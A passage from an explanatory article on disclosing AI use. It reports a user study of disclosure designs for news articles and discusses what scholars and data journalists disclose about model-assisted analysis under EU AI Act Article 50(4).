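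No design was best at everything. Participants found the role-based timeline clearer than the text or the chatbot. The chatbot gave the most information, but it was the hardest to understand and took the longest, averaging 150 seconds per trial compared with 110 to 116 for the others. Participants most often ranked the text last, and one compared it to a legal disclaimer. They most often ranked the task-based timeline first, although nine didn't notice that they could point at it for details, so a newspaper that adopted it would do better to show the details by default.

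The experiment probably understates the differences between designs. Participants saw each version of an article four times, so by the later trials they could remember who had written it. The experiment also tested only the two extremes. Many real articles fall between them, such as the Cleveland.com stories that a model drafts from a reporter's notes, and readers need the most help with these.

The researchers also did not ask whether the disclosures helped people judge if an article was accurate. In interviews, eight participants said that disclosures would make them read more critically, and two said they might stop reading outlets that disclosed AI use. Fifteen wanted to see such designs on news sites. But the participants were reacting to low-stakes stories in a laboratory, where they had to look at the disclosure before going on, while most readers of a news site might never scroll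 down to it.

### When the model does the analysis

Scholars face the same question of what to disclose. Sorrentino and colleagues state at the end of their review that they used language models only for formatting and language help, such as proofreading, and that they conceived and wrote all the substance themselves. This disclosure is reasonable when a model has polished the prose, but it would be far too little if a model had coded the data. A reader would then need the model's version, the prompts and the rules for human checking to judge the findings or repeat the work, and would also want to know whether human reviewers saw the model's labels before choosing their own.

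Article 50(4) wouldn't require any of this. Academic peer review is one of the Commission's examples of human review, and a research centre's blog can qualify for the exemption through internal peer review. But a peer reviewer normally reads the paper, not the thousands of labels behind it. And if a researcher writes the paper herself and uses a model only to label the data, the text isn't AI-generated, so the duty to disclose probably doesn't arise.

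The same applies to data journalism. A newspaper could report that populism had doubled in campaign speeches, based on labels that nobody had checked, and this rule would not require it to notify readers as long as a journalist wrote the article. The Greek team told its readers much more than such a rule would have required, including ChatGPT's role in the project. Few readers will open its dataset, but other researchers can use it to check the team's work.
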